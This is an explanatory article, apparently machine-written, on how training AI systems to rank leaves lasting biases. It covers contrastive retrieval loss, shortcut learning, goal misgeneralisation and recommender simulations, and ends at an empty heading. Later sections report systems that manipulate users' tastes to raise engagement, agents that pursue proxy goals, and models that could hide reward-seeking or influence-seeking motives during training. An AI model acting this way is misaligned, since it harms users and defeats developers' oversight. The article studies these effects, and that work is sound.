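# How Training an AI System to Rank Shapes What It Later Treats as Important

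## What a ranking objective is and how its effects could outlast it

A ranking objective is the measure a machine-learning system learns to order items by. Search engines order documents by their estimated relevance to a query. Social media feeds order posts by the actions viewers are likely to take in response. Developers of AI assistants use people's choices between pairs of answers to train reward models, which score an assistant's responses. In each case, developers pick a narrow measure, and the system improves on it over a very large number of examples.

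Researchers in information retrieval, recommender systems and AI alignment have each studied parts of what that training leaves behind. An imprint is a bias that comes from training on one objective and remains after the task changes, the developers remove the objective, or training continues on something else.

### How a ranker works

A ranker starts with a set of candidate items small enough to score one by one. A scoring function gives each candidate a number, and the system sorts the candidates by that number. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes this process on a network of 1.2 billion members. Several sources supply candidate posts, and a model predicts how likely the member is to take each of several actions, such as liking a post, commenting on it or dwelling on it for longer than a set time. A formula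 combines the predictions into one score, the system sorts the posts, and some business rules adjust the sorted list. The social network X, formerly Twitter, builds its "For You" feed in much the same order. According to the documentation X (2026) released with its code, candidates come partly from accounts the viewer follows and partly from a search across everyone else's posts, and filters remove duplicates, old posts and posts by blocked authors before scoring.

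The scoring model learns from labels. In search, a label may be a human assessor's judgement that a document answers a query. In a feed, it is usually logged behaviour. LinkedIn trains on posts it showed to members, with labels that record what each member did. It keeps a random sample of only about one in ten of the displays that drew no click. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to lower a loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the labels. LinkedIn's loss is binary cross-entropy. Suppose the model predicted a probability of 0.10 that a member would comment. If the member did comment, the loss is −ln 0.10, or about 2.3; if not, it is −ln 0.90, or about 0.11. Over many examples, this loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the training data. Other rankers learn from pairs of items, and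 their loss falls as the preferred item's score rises above the other's.

Neither kind of loss depends on why the member commented or whether they were later glad they did. Any feature that helps predict the label lowers the loss, including a shortcut, which predicts the label without being what the label is meant to measure.

### Relevance, salience and engagement as proxies

Three objectives recur in the research. Relevance is how well an item matches what a person is looking for. Salience is how prominent a piece of information is in what a system selects or keeps, such as a summary. Engagement covers recorded user actions such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time. Each is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something the designers or users want but cannot measure directly.

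An assessor who labels relevance typically sees a short query that somebody else typed and has to guess what that person needed. Clicks come from the person with the need, but they have faults too. Gong, Ai and colleagues (2026) list three in *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*: people click more on results near the top, they can only choose from what the engine displays, and they trust the top results more than the rest. Salience labels often come from existing summaries, so a sentence counts as important if one writer, with one purpose in mind, happened to keep it.

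Engagement has become the usual objective on large platforms. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), recommenders of the mid-2000s aimed mainly at relevance, and platforms later converged on viewing time, completion, shares and comments. These signals are plentiful and record what people do rather than what they say. Designers assume that this behaviour shows what people want or value. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) calls the assumption useful for personalisation but imperfect, because behavioural signals collected in bulk reflect fast emotional reactions more than considered choices. *Agentic AI* notes that it is still unresolved whether viewing time tracks satisfaction. Engagement is also a proxy for what the platform wants, such as the advertising revenue a video service gains from longer viewing (*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent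 Preferences*, 2025).

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it their target. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts how Gao, Schulman and Hilton demonstrated a version of this for reward models in 2023. As optimisation grew stronger, the proxy score kept rising, but quality peaked and then declined. They measured quality with a fixed second model that stood in for human raters.

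### A feed with two posts

A small example makes the role of the objective concrete. A feed scores each post by a weighted sum of two predictions, the probability that the viewer likes the post and the probability that the viewer replies to it:

score = (like weight × P(like)) + (reply weight × P(reply))

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | Score with weights 1 and 10 | Score with weights 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
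| A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.05 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.17 |

When a reply counts ten times as much as a like, post A wins by a factor of three. When the two count the same, post B comes first by a small margin. The order changes where a reply is worth 1.25 likes. Nothing about the posts, the viewer or the predictions differs between the two columns of scores. (These action weights are settings in a formula and are distinct from the model weights that training adjusts.)

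*Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Instagram's feed ranking as a weighted sum of engagement predictions, though the deployed formula also multiplies some groups of terms. It calls tuned combinations of this kind standard in large-scale systems. At Instagram, an automatic search tunes the weights against a few top-level company metrics. In *ReAlign*, Yan and Li (2025) set their weights by hand to reflect business importance, and *AgenticRecTune* (2026) describes AI agents that propose the settings.

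The ten-to-one ratio in the example is also realistic. X published its action weights in August 2026, and Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, reported 0.5 for a like and about 5 for a reply. Copying a post's link to share it counted 20, and reporting a post counted −234. X's developers later clarified that each weight is multiplied by the predicted probability that the particular viewer will take that action, and that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*). Many readers had taken the −234 to mean that one report cancels 468 likes.

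The figures have since changed. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread in which a private user, Mick, interprets later code, gives 0.708 for a like. It also describes new labels for posts that push people to reply. Predicted replies would no longer count towards the score of such posts, although Mick could not confirm that the rule was live. If people write posts to attract replies because replies raise the score, the reply count becomes a worse measure of conversation, as Goodhart's law predicts.

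*Weight Coding* (2026) reports a live test on Pinterest of six altered versions of a retrieval model, each chosen because it was better at finding items that users would engage with in any way. Each test group had about ten million users and ran for about a week. All six versions raised the rate of close-up views, which dominate the engagement data, but saves could fall. An objective that nominally covers all engagement can therefore favour whichever action is most common. The engineers then switched to an objective built around saves, with penalties for losing clicks. The changes in close-ups and saves appeared while the altered models were running, so the test cannot show whether any would have lasted after the models were removed.

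### Three senses of "important"

For an AI system, treating something as important can mean representing it, selecting it, or speaking or acting as if the system values it.

A model represents a feature if a researcher can recover that feature from the numbers inside the model. Many search models turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, and their training determines which differences between texts change those numbers. Selection is easier to see. It means which items end up at the top of the list or in the summary. The last sense applies mainly to language models, which can answer a question about priorities or carry out a task that doesn't involve a list. One can measure whether a system behaves as if something is important without deciding whether the system has values.

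What a model predicts, what it states and what determines its ranking can differ. Setting the reply weight in the two-post feed to zero leaves the model's reply predictions as accurate as before, but they no longer affect selection. A language model could likewise state that accuracy matters most and still put the most inflammatory post first when asked to order a feed. A single prediction can also mix information about the post and the viewer. On Instagram, Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between the predicted chance of a like and the viewer's own past rate of liking, so much of the prediction reflects the viewer's habits and would be similar for almost any post.

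### Where an effect can persist

The effects of ranking can last in the model's weights, in users and their networks, or in the data the platform logged while the old ranking was in use.

Effects in the model weights depend on the order of training. Most current language models are first pretrained to predict the next word or word-piece across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts the pretrained weights on a narrower set of data, such as pairs of queries and matching documents. It usually uses far less data, so much of what the model learned earlier can survive. LinkedIn fine-tuned a small general language model, Qwen3, to turn members' profiles into embeddings for its feed ranker. Rankers can go through a similar sequence without any general text. Yan and Li train a re-ranker, the component that arranges the final short list, first to imitate lists that a platform had already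 displayed and only then to score well on a reward. Reward training from a random start tends to be unstable, but imitating first means that the new ranking starts from the old one.

The effects of a ranking objective can persist in users' habits, tastes and connections. A user on X may have followed an account only because the feed kept showing its posts. X draws candidate posts from followed accounts, so that account's posts will keep entering the pool after the ranking formula changes, even if the model has entirely new weights. Inspecting the model would not reveal such effects, but platform experiments that turn ranking off for some users can detect them.

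Logged data are the least obvious way a ranking objective's effects can outlast it. Gong and colleagues model a click as the product of exposure and relevance, so an item that the system never showed gets no click, however relevant it is. Take two documents that half of all searchers would click on if they saw them. If the old ranking showed one to 90 per cent of searchers and the other to 10 per cent, the logged click rates are 45 and 5 per cent, and a new model trained on the raw logs will score the first document far above the second, even though they are equally relevant. The usual correction divides each observation by the probability of exposure, which brings both rates back to 50 per cent. It requires accurate exposure probabilities, fails for items that had no chance of appearing, and does not correct for the extra trust people place in top results.

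A new ranking model can inherit a preference from an old one even if the two share no weights, because the old model affects the data used to train the new one. LinkedIn updates its ranking models every day on new interactions with posts that the previous day's model selected. Hertel and colleagues report that popularity signals remain crucial to the accuracy of LinkedIn's newest ranker. A post's popularity depends in part on how often earlier rankings displayed it.

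A ranking objective's effects could persist in the model's weights, in its users and their networks, or in the logged data. Experiments can separate these by changing one and holding the others fixed. If a frozen model shows a bias on inputs that the old ranking did not affect, the bias is in its weights. To find what remains in users and their networks, researchers can give a chronological feed to people who had used the ranked feed and to comparable people who had not, then compare the two groups. To find which effects pass through the data, they can train a model from scratch on the old logs.

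### Three tests of an imprint

The definition of an imprint gives three tests, and a study may meet one of them without meeting the others.

Researchers train a model to rank and then give it a different task where the ranking objective doesn't matter, such as grouping documents by topic after it has learned to retrieve them by relevance. They have to compare the model with itself before the ranking training, or with a copy that had other training of similar length. Otherwise they could mistake a bias from pretraining for an effect of ranking.

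*Removal of the objective.* Researchers remove the objective, leave everything else unchanged and measure again. In the two-post feed, lowering the reply weight from 10 to 1 reverses the order at once, so the formula itself has no lasting effect. Instagram's engineers rely on this property when they add a term to their formula, a configuration change that they can ship within hours and undo as quickly. If the feed still favoured posts like A a month after such a change, the cause would have to be in the model weights, the users or the logs. Systems that learn a single score directly from the objective have no separate formula to change, so for them removal means withdrawing the reward or the ranking instruction while keeping the trained weights.

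*Further training.* The model continues to learn from other data, and the researchers track whether the bias fades. This is often the hardest of the three tests to pass because training can now work against the bias, but the result depends heavily on the new data. If the new examples never involve a preference, it may survive simply because nothing in the loss acts to change it. On a live platform, by contrast, new logs can restore a bias as fast as training removes it. Persistence through daily updates is therefore weak evidence of an imprint in the weights unless the later data come from a source the old ranking did not influence.

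## Why training to rank can teach unintended preferences

The theoretical argument that training to rank leaves imprints starts with the fact that a ranking loss doesn't depend on why the right item ranked higher. The argument is most precise for search models, where the loss has a known optimum.

### The contrastive loss

Search models that compare embeddings usually learn by contrastive training, which raises the score of a matching query-document pair above the scores of non-matching pairs. A standard loss for this is InfoNCE, introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). Each training example has a query, one matching document (the positive) and K other documents (the negatives). The model scores every document, often by taking the dot product of its embedding with the query's, and the loss is

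loss = −ln ( e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + e^(s₁/τ) + … + e^(s_K/τ)) )

Here s⁺ is the positive's score, s₁ to s_K are the negatives' scores, and τ, the temperature, controls how much differences in score matter. The fraction is the probability the model gives to the positive being the match. If τ is 1, the positive scores 2, and two negatives score 1 and 0, then the probability is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41.

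*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) derives the gradients of this loss, which determine how each training step moves the embeddings. A step pulls the positive towards the query in proportion to one minus its probability, here 0.33, and pushes each negative away in proportion to its probability, here 0.24 and 0.09. The size of each pull or push depends only on the scores. If most positives are well written and most negatives are not, training adjusts the parts of the model that respond to good writing in a similar way in example after example, whatever the queries are about.

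With unlimited data and a flexible enough scorer, training ends with the exponentiated score proportional to a density ratio, which measures how much more often a document appears as this query's match than as a negative. The number of negatives does not change this optimum. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) notes that the loss fixes the ratio only up to a multiplicative constant. The constant doesn't matter in a search engine, because multiplying every document's ratio by the same amount leaves their order unchanged.

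Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, use this optimum to show how surface features enter a relevance score. They describe a document by its meaning, M, and its artifacts, A, which are surface properties such as fluency or specific vocabulary. Writing p⁺ for frequencies among positives and p⁻ for frequencies among negatives, the chain rule of probability splits the best possible score for a query q into two parts and a constant:

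score = ln ( p⁺(M | q) / p⁻(M | q) ) + ln ( p⁺(A | q, M) / p⁻(A | q, M) ) + C(q)

The first part depends only on meaning. The second is zero when artifacts are equally common among positives and negatives that have the same meaning and answer the same query. Otherwise, a scorer that uses only meaning will generally fall short of the optimum.

This condition requires more than a raw gap in fluency between positives and negatives, which suggests but doesn't establish that the artifact term is present. Positives could be more fluent on average just because fluent writers cover the subjects people search for, and the meaning term would then account for the difference. The choice of negatives also affects the result. Many engineers use other queries' positives as negatives, so that both sides of the comparison come from the same pool and general differences in style shrink. If negatives come from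 the whole collection, the comparison also includes any differences between labelled documents and the rest.

Huang and colleagues then use a straight line to approximate how the embedding changes when the artifact changes slightly. If that line points in much the same direction for documents on different subjects, the artifact occupies a single direction in the embedding space, and the dot product adds its effect to the score. The approximation holds only for small changes, and the optimum assumes an unrestricted scorer, whereas a real retriever has fixed-length embeddings and finite training. The theory shows that the loss favours such a shortcut, but it takes experiments to show whether a given retriever has learned it. Huang and colleagues report that relevance training did move three retrievers towards machine-written text.

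### A worked example with a mark

The size of the effect is easy to calculate in a model with two features. Let

score = match + w × mark

where match measures how well the content fits the query, mark is 1 if the document carries some irrelevant sign and 0 if it does not, and training chooses w. In the training data, 90 per cent of relevant documents and 10 per cent of irrelevant ones carry the mark. The model learns from pairs, one relevant document and one irrelevant, with the pairwise logistic loss. This is InfoNCE with a single negative and a temperature of 1.

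Suppose first that match is the same for every document. Then only the mark can distinguish the documents in a pair.

| Relevant document | Irrelevant document | Share of pairs | Loss at w = 0 | Loss at w = 4.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | Unmarked | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Unmarked | Marked | 0.01 | 0.69 | 4.41 |
| Both marked or both unmarked | | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Average over all pairs | | | 0.69 | 0.18 |

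The value of w doesn't affect the loss on pairs where both documents are marked or neither is. In the other pairs, the marked document is the relevant one 81 times as often as it is the irrelevant one. The loss is lowest when the model gives the marked document the same 81-to-1 odds of being relevant, so e^w = 0.81/0.01 and w = ln 81, or about 4.4. An unmarked relevant document then ties with a marked irrelevant one only if its match score is about 4.4 points higher. The formula of Huang and colleagues gives the same result, since its artifact term is ln 9 for a marked document and −ln 9 for an unmarked one, a difference of ln 81.

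Informative content does not necessarily stop a model from relying on the mark. Suppose match is measured as a log density ratio and is independent of the mark within each group. The two terms then add, and the best w is still 4.4. Even a model that scores content well gains from using the mark as long as the content leaves some doubt. The pressure to use the mark almost disappears when the content leaves no doubt. If every relevant document already outscores its rival by 10 points, the slope of the loss at w = 0 falls from 0.4 to about 0.00004, and training barely moves w.

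The weight w depends on the imbalance. If the mark is on 60 per cent of relevant documents and 40 per cent of irrelevant ones, w is about 0.8. At 50 per cent in both groups it is 0, and if the original percentages are swapped it is −4.4. If every relevant document and no irrelevant one has the mark, w has no finite optimum and grows until training stops or another constraint limits it. In *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026) tested a similar setup with real retrievers, adding a short tag to 100, 90 or 50 per cent of relevant documents and to 0, 10 or 50 per cent of unjudged ones, respectively. Retrievers trained on the unbalanced versions had more trouble finding untagged documents. In the two-feature model, w × mark is a relevance prior because it favours a document regardless of the query.

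Ordinary search data are much less lopsided. Huang and colleagues compared relevant passages with the rest of a widely used search collection and measured a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation in perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If perplexity were normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, the optimal weight would be roughly 0.2 points per standard deviation. A weight that small could reorder close candidates but would rarely lift an off-topic document.

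### Shortcuts and suppressed features

The same problem appears throughout machine learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests and fails under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learned the locations and ignored the shapes, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved.

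Held-out data from the same source cannot expose such a rule. In the marked collection, a ranker that ignores content and always puts the marked document first, guessing when the marks are equal, ranks the relevant document first in 90 per cent of pairs. On a test set with balanced marks, it does so in 50 per cent. Geirhos and colleagues argue that larger datasets do not solve this, because systematic biases remain at any scale. They trace part of the problem to discriminative training, in which a model will use any feature sufficient to separate the categories, even one that is a small part of what defines them. Architecture also affects which shortcuts a model can learn. The star-and-moon network connected every pixel to every unit, and a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, could not have learned its shortcut.

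Training can also discard information. Robinson and colleagues use the term feature suppression for when a model uses some predictive features and ignores others. In their formal definition, an encoder suppresses a feature if the distribution of its embeddings is the same whatever value the feature takes. For example, an encoder would suppress a document's date if changing the date didn't change the distribution of embeddings.

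A low loss provably does not prevent an encoder from suppressing a feature. With very many negatives and uniformly distributed features, an encoder can reach the minimum InfoNCE loss whether it suppresses a given feature or keeps it. A companion result is that if the query, the positive and all the negatives share certain features, any encoder that minimises the loss suppresses those features, because they cannot help to pick out the match.

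Robinson and colleagues looked for the effect in images that varied in colour, shape and texture, with ten values of each. Across 33 encoders trained with different settings, those with a lower loss tended to predict colour more accurately and shape and texture less accurately. With harder negatives, the encoders learned shape and texture better and colour worse. Perturbing the embeddings to weaken whichever features already separated a pair reduced the suppression.

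By this reasoning, if a search engineer picks negative examples on the same topic as the query, training does less to make the model represent topic, which could hurt its performance on a later task such as sorting documents by topic. But the results are for image encoders, and the proofs apply to a fully optimised model. A language model that already has a wide range of features before relevance training may keep many of them, especially if the training is short.

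### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A system that takes actions can learn a shortcut that leads it to pursue the wrong goal skilfully, whereas a shortcut in a classifier only produces wrong labels. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by adjusting its behaviour according to a numerical reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralisation as what happens when an agent in a new environment keeps its abilities but gets little reward because it appears to pursue a different objective from the intended one.

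In the main demonstration, researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it avoids obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. Another agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When it was offered a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time.

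Training to rank can teach a system an unintended preference only if the training is varied enough to teach general skills and some proxy matches the intended goal during training but differs from it later. The proxy also tends to be easier to learn than the goal, either because it uses simpler features or because it gives more frequent feedback. These conditions don't guarantee that the system will learn the unintended preference, since much depends on what the architecture and training method make easiest to learn.

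Different parts of one agent can learn different proxies. The CoinRun agent included a critic, a component that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent stood at the end wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent walked straight through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. It left the position with the highest estimated reward, so a researcher who inspected only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

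In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of a level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues varied the target's position within one corner of a maze, the agent relied on location until the region where the target could appear was quite large.

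Ranking data may be harder to repair than CoinRun's training levels. In CoinRun, the coin always brings the reward, so if even a few levels place it somewhere other than the end, running to the end becomes strictly worse than seeking the coin. Relevance labels and clicks are noisy, and a document's content seldom predicts them perfectly. In the two-feature example, 10 per cent of relevant documents already lack the mark, and w is still 4.4.

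Many complaints about engagement ranking describe what Langosco and colleagues call reward misspecification, in which a system does well on an objective that its designers chose badly. An example is a feed that learns to promote outrage because outrage attracts replies, and continues to attract them. The feed would show goal misgeneralisation if it kept promoting outrage to users who do not reply to it, and so scored poorly on its own objective. That case is closer to an imprint, because the preference persists even where it no longer improves the measure that produced it.

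### What reward does to a system

*Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by Alex Turner, argues that training a system with a reward does not necessarily make it want that reward. A system trained on clicks, for example, may not come to want clicks. In reinforcement learning, reward makes the computations that led to it more likely to run again in similar situations. Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever an AI puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the AI to recognise the rubbish and pick it up. The AI has never been rewarded for planning to reach the button, so training has given it no particular reason to seek the button.

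Some theorems guarantee that an algorithm converges on the policy that earns the most reward. Turner replies that their conditions fail in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself. Another counterargument is that training selects for systems that get high reward, so it should produce systems that seek reward. Turner answers that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal in training is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success and produced people who care about many other things.

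Turner's argument implies that training to rank is less likely to produce a drive for engagement itself, but it still allows for most of the imprints that the contrastive theory predicts. The red object in Turner's essay plays the same role as the mark. An imprint would be a set of habits that earned reward in the past, so it could persist after the reward stops. Turner limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods but suggests that a similar lesson holds for loss signals. *Two notions of a goal* draws a related distinction between the success metric that guides learning and the target states that guide action. If a system stops learning when it is deployed, only the target states remain active.

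*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay of December 2025, allows for both outcomes. A system that seeks reward, one that performs well to gain influence for some long-term aim, and one with a patchwork of narrow drives could all earn top scores in the same training. They would act differently afterwards, so developers cannot tell from good behaviour in training which one they have. The essay notes that a patchwork does worse in unfamiliar situations, which favours more general motives, but that it could suffice if training used only a few kinds of reward. Training a ranker on a single fixed objective is an extreme case of this. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the model omits reflection, through which a capable system might revise its own motives.

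### Whether pretrained tendencies dominate

Training a model to rank might have only slight effects, because fine-tuning is small compared with pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) both find that reinforcement learning changes a minority of the weights. In the second study, more than 70 per cent of the weights did not change.

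The number of weights that change is a poor guide to how much behaviour changes. In the same experiments, training only the affected weights produced virtually the same model as training all of them, so changing a small share of the weights can have the full effect of training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, changed most of the weights. Relevance training is normally supervised, so the finding about sparse updates applies more to assistants trained on a reward than to retrievers.

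Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as giving different answers to the same choice when it is described as a survival rate or a death rate. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same fine-tuning data. This fits Anthropic's account, in which a language model can simulate a vast range of characters and the assistant that users meet is one of them.

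Fine-tuning still changed individual biases a lot. On a test of how far a model's beliefs sway its judgement of logical arguments, scored from −1 to 1, the original instruction tuning moved T5 from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo from 0.04 to −0.32. Instruction data also contain no label that a framing effect would help to predict, whereas in a marked search collection every use of the mark lowers the loss. Itzhak and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence about incidental biases but weaker evidence about a bias that training directly rewards.

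*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports experiments suggesting that models trained further after alignment tend to keep the patterns they learned in pretraining and forget those from the smaller alignment stage, and that this tendency is stronger when the model and the pretraining data are larger. If training to rank behaves like alignment in this respect, its effects should be among the first that further training removes.

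### A scorer's bias and an agent's values

A retriever receives two texts and returns a number. It makes no plans, and it can favour fluent documents without pursuing fluency as a person would. Langosco and colleagues' formal test compares how well a sequence of actions is explained by an agent pursuing an objective or by a device following a fixed policy. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability above 0.99 that a misgeneralising policy was an agent, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorised its moves and got stuck. The test can't be applied to a retriever, which produces no such sequence. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes more broadly that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, whether from behaviour or from a model's internal states.

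The objection holds for a retriever used on its own. The contrastive theory covers two of the three senses of "important", representation and selection, and gives no reason to attribute values to the retriever. These senses are harder to separate in a language model that uses the same weights to rank, converse and act. A scorer's bias can also reach an agent through training. If a reward model favours long answers, an assistant trained on its scores is reinforced for writing them.

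### What each account predicts

The disagreements lead to different predictions about experimental results. Turner's argument belongs with the account in the first row because both imply that training strengthens whatever accompanied success.

| Account | Rebalanced training data | A new task | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking data teach shortcuts | The bias shrinks, and reversed data reverse it | The bias reappears if the task uses the trained embeddings or scores | The bias fades on balanced data and may survive where the feature is absent |
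| Pretrained tendencies dominate | The bias changes little | Behaviour stays close to the pretrained model's | The model drifts back towards pretraining |
| Scorers have biases but no values | The bias shrinks | The bias affects selection but not stated priorities or plans | The bias fades on balanced data |

Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, use the shortcut account to predict how the position of answers in training documents affects a retriever's preferences. If the positive examples have their answers near the beginning, the retriever should learn to favour early answers. Moving the answers to the end should reverse the preference, and spreading them evenly should flatten it. They also predict that when the training data conflict with a preference left by pretraining, the retriever will follow the training data. This last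 prediction best distinguishes the accounts, because a model that kept its original preference would count against the shortcut explanation.

Suppose the model in the two-feature example, with w at 4.4, is trained further on data where half of each group carries the mark and match is again uninformative. The average loss is 1.45 at w = 4.4 and 0.69 at w = 0, so training steadily removes the bias. If no document in the new data carries the mark, w stays at 4.4. In a real network, the same weights serve many features, so training on unmarked documents could still change w by accident.

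There is good evidence that image classifiers can inherit biases from earlier training. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, found that these biases can persist even when developers remove them from the fine-tuning data. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found that models inherit biases, but that relatively minor changes to the fine-tuning data could correct them, often with little loss of performance. How easily fine-tuning corrects a bias seems to depend on the bias and on the new data.

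The shortcut account predicts behaviour on new tasks most firmly when those tasks reuse the trained embeddings. A classifier built on these embeddings could pick up the direction that encodes the mark, and it would have trouble recovering a feature that training had suppressed. The mathematics does not imply that a language model trained to rank fluent documents first would say, when asked, that fluency matters more than accuracy. That would require training to change something the model also uses outside ranking, as in emergent misalignment, where narrow fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks.

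## Simulations of recommenders that change what users want

In the theory of shortcuts, the training data is fixed. A recommender, however, keeps learning from people who have already responded to its recommendations and whose tastes may have changed since. Researchers have studied this mostly in simulation, where they can read a user's preferences directly and simulate the same user again with a different recommender.

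In each turn of the feedback loop, the recommender ranks items, users react, their tastes may change, and the platform retrains the recommender on the new reactions.

### A loop through the data

The loop can distort recommendations even if tastes never change. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated 100 users with fixed tastes (*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, 2017). In each round, ten new items arrived and every user picked one, based on its position in the list and a good but imperfect sense of how much they would enjoy it. The researchers trained some recommenders once, after 50 rounds, and retrained others in every round after the first ten. They measured how much each user's choices overlapped with those of the most similar user, and compared this with the overlap under an ideal recommender with perfect information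 about what each user would enjoy.

When a recommender was trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. With repeated training, the overlap rose above the ideal level for every recommender except a random one, and it kept growing without a matching gain in enjoyment. Users who benefited less from the platform generally made choices closer to their neighbour's.

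The simplest recommender ranked items by popularity, which depends on earlier rankings. It made the whole population more alike than any other method did. Matrix factorisation, which infers hidden traits of users and items from past choices, made similar users converge about as much as a recommender based on item tags did, but it spread consumption less evenly across items.

*T-RECS* (2021), which describes a tool for running such simulations, calls this loop through the data "algorithmic confounding". Chaney and colleagues held users' tastes fixed, so their result applies only to behaviour and logged data. In a preliminary test, reweighting the logs reduced the convergence and raised enjoyment, so reweighting can correct part of the problem without changing the users.

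### A loop through tastes

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates a user whose interests change in response to recommendations. The user's interest in each of 100 items is represented by a number. At 0, the user clicks on the item half the time, and at 2, 88 per cent of the time. The recommender shows five items at each step. Clicking on an item changes the user's interest in it by a small amount, and ignoring it changes that interest by the same amount in the opposite direction. The amount differs between items. Where it is positive, each click increases the user's interest in the item, which makes another click more likely when the item is shown again.

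The researchers ran five recommenders for 5,000 steps. One always showed the items for which clicks raised interest fastest. It maximised long-term engagement and moved interests away from their starting point fastest. The second fastest was a recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly and showed the five items that interested the user most. Two learning algorithms that sometimes try less familiar items moved interests more slowly, and random selection was the slowest. Under every recommender except the random one, the user's strongest interests and the recommendations soon narrowed to the same five items.

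Better predictions therefore did not protect against the drift. Adding a little random noise to the recommender with perfect knowledge sped up the drift, because the recommender came across items that changed users' interests faster. More noise slowed it. The best remedies were continual random exploration and a catalogue that grew at least linearly over time, so that the recommender did not have to keep repeating items.

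High ratings are weak evidence of a recommender's quality when its recommendations change what users like. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) models users whose preferences move towards items they like and away from items they dislike. If a user's affinity for an item starts at 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, and each viewing moves the user's preferences with a step size of 0.1, the paper's formula gives an affinity of 0.81 after 20 viewings and 0.99 after 40. A recommender can get nearly perfect ratings by finding one item the user mildly likes and showing it repeatedly.

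### Short-sighted and long-term recommenders

A recommender can change a user's tastes even if its objective doesn't reward the change. For example, a user might click on 30 per cent of the gardening posts they see and, at first, 20 per cent of the political quarrels. Each quarrel they see raises their chance of clicking on the next one by 5 percentage points, until it reaches 60 per cent.

| Steps counted | Expected clicks, gardening only | Expected clicks, quarrels only |
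|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 4.20 |

A recommender that maximises the next click shows gardening posts. One that uses reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over ten steps does better by showing quarrels from the start. It loses some clicks early but gains more later because the quarrels change the user's taste, and its reward includes that gain.

The short-sighted recommender may also end up showing quarrels, by accident. If exploration shows the user three quarrels, the chance of a click on the next one is 35 per cent, and the recommender chooses quarrels from then on, even though its objective never gave it credit for showing the first three.

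This contrast has exceptions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that a one-step objective can reward influence that has an immediate benefit. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but reduces trust later. A longer horizon lets the objective include that loss, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But it also makes slower kinds of influence possible and gives them time to raise reward. The paper proves a version of this for a simple class of models in which a user's tastes can change once and never change back. If the average reward after the change exceeds the best average without it, causing the change is optimal over a long enough horizon.

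### Hidden incentives

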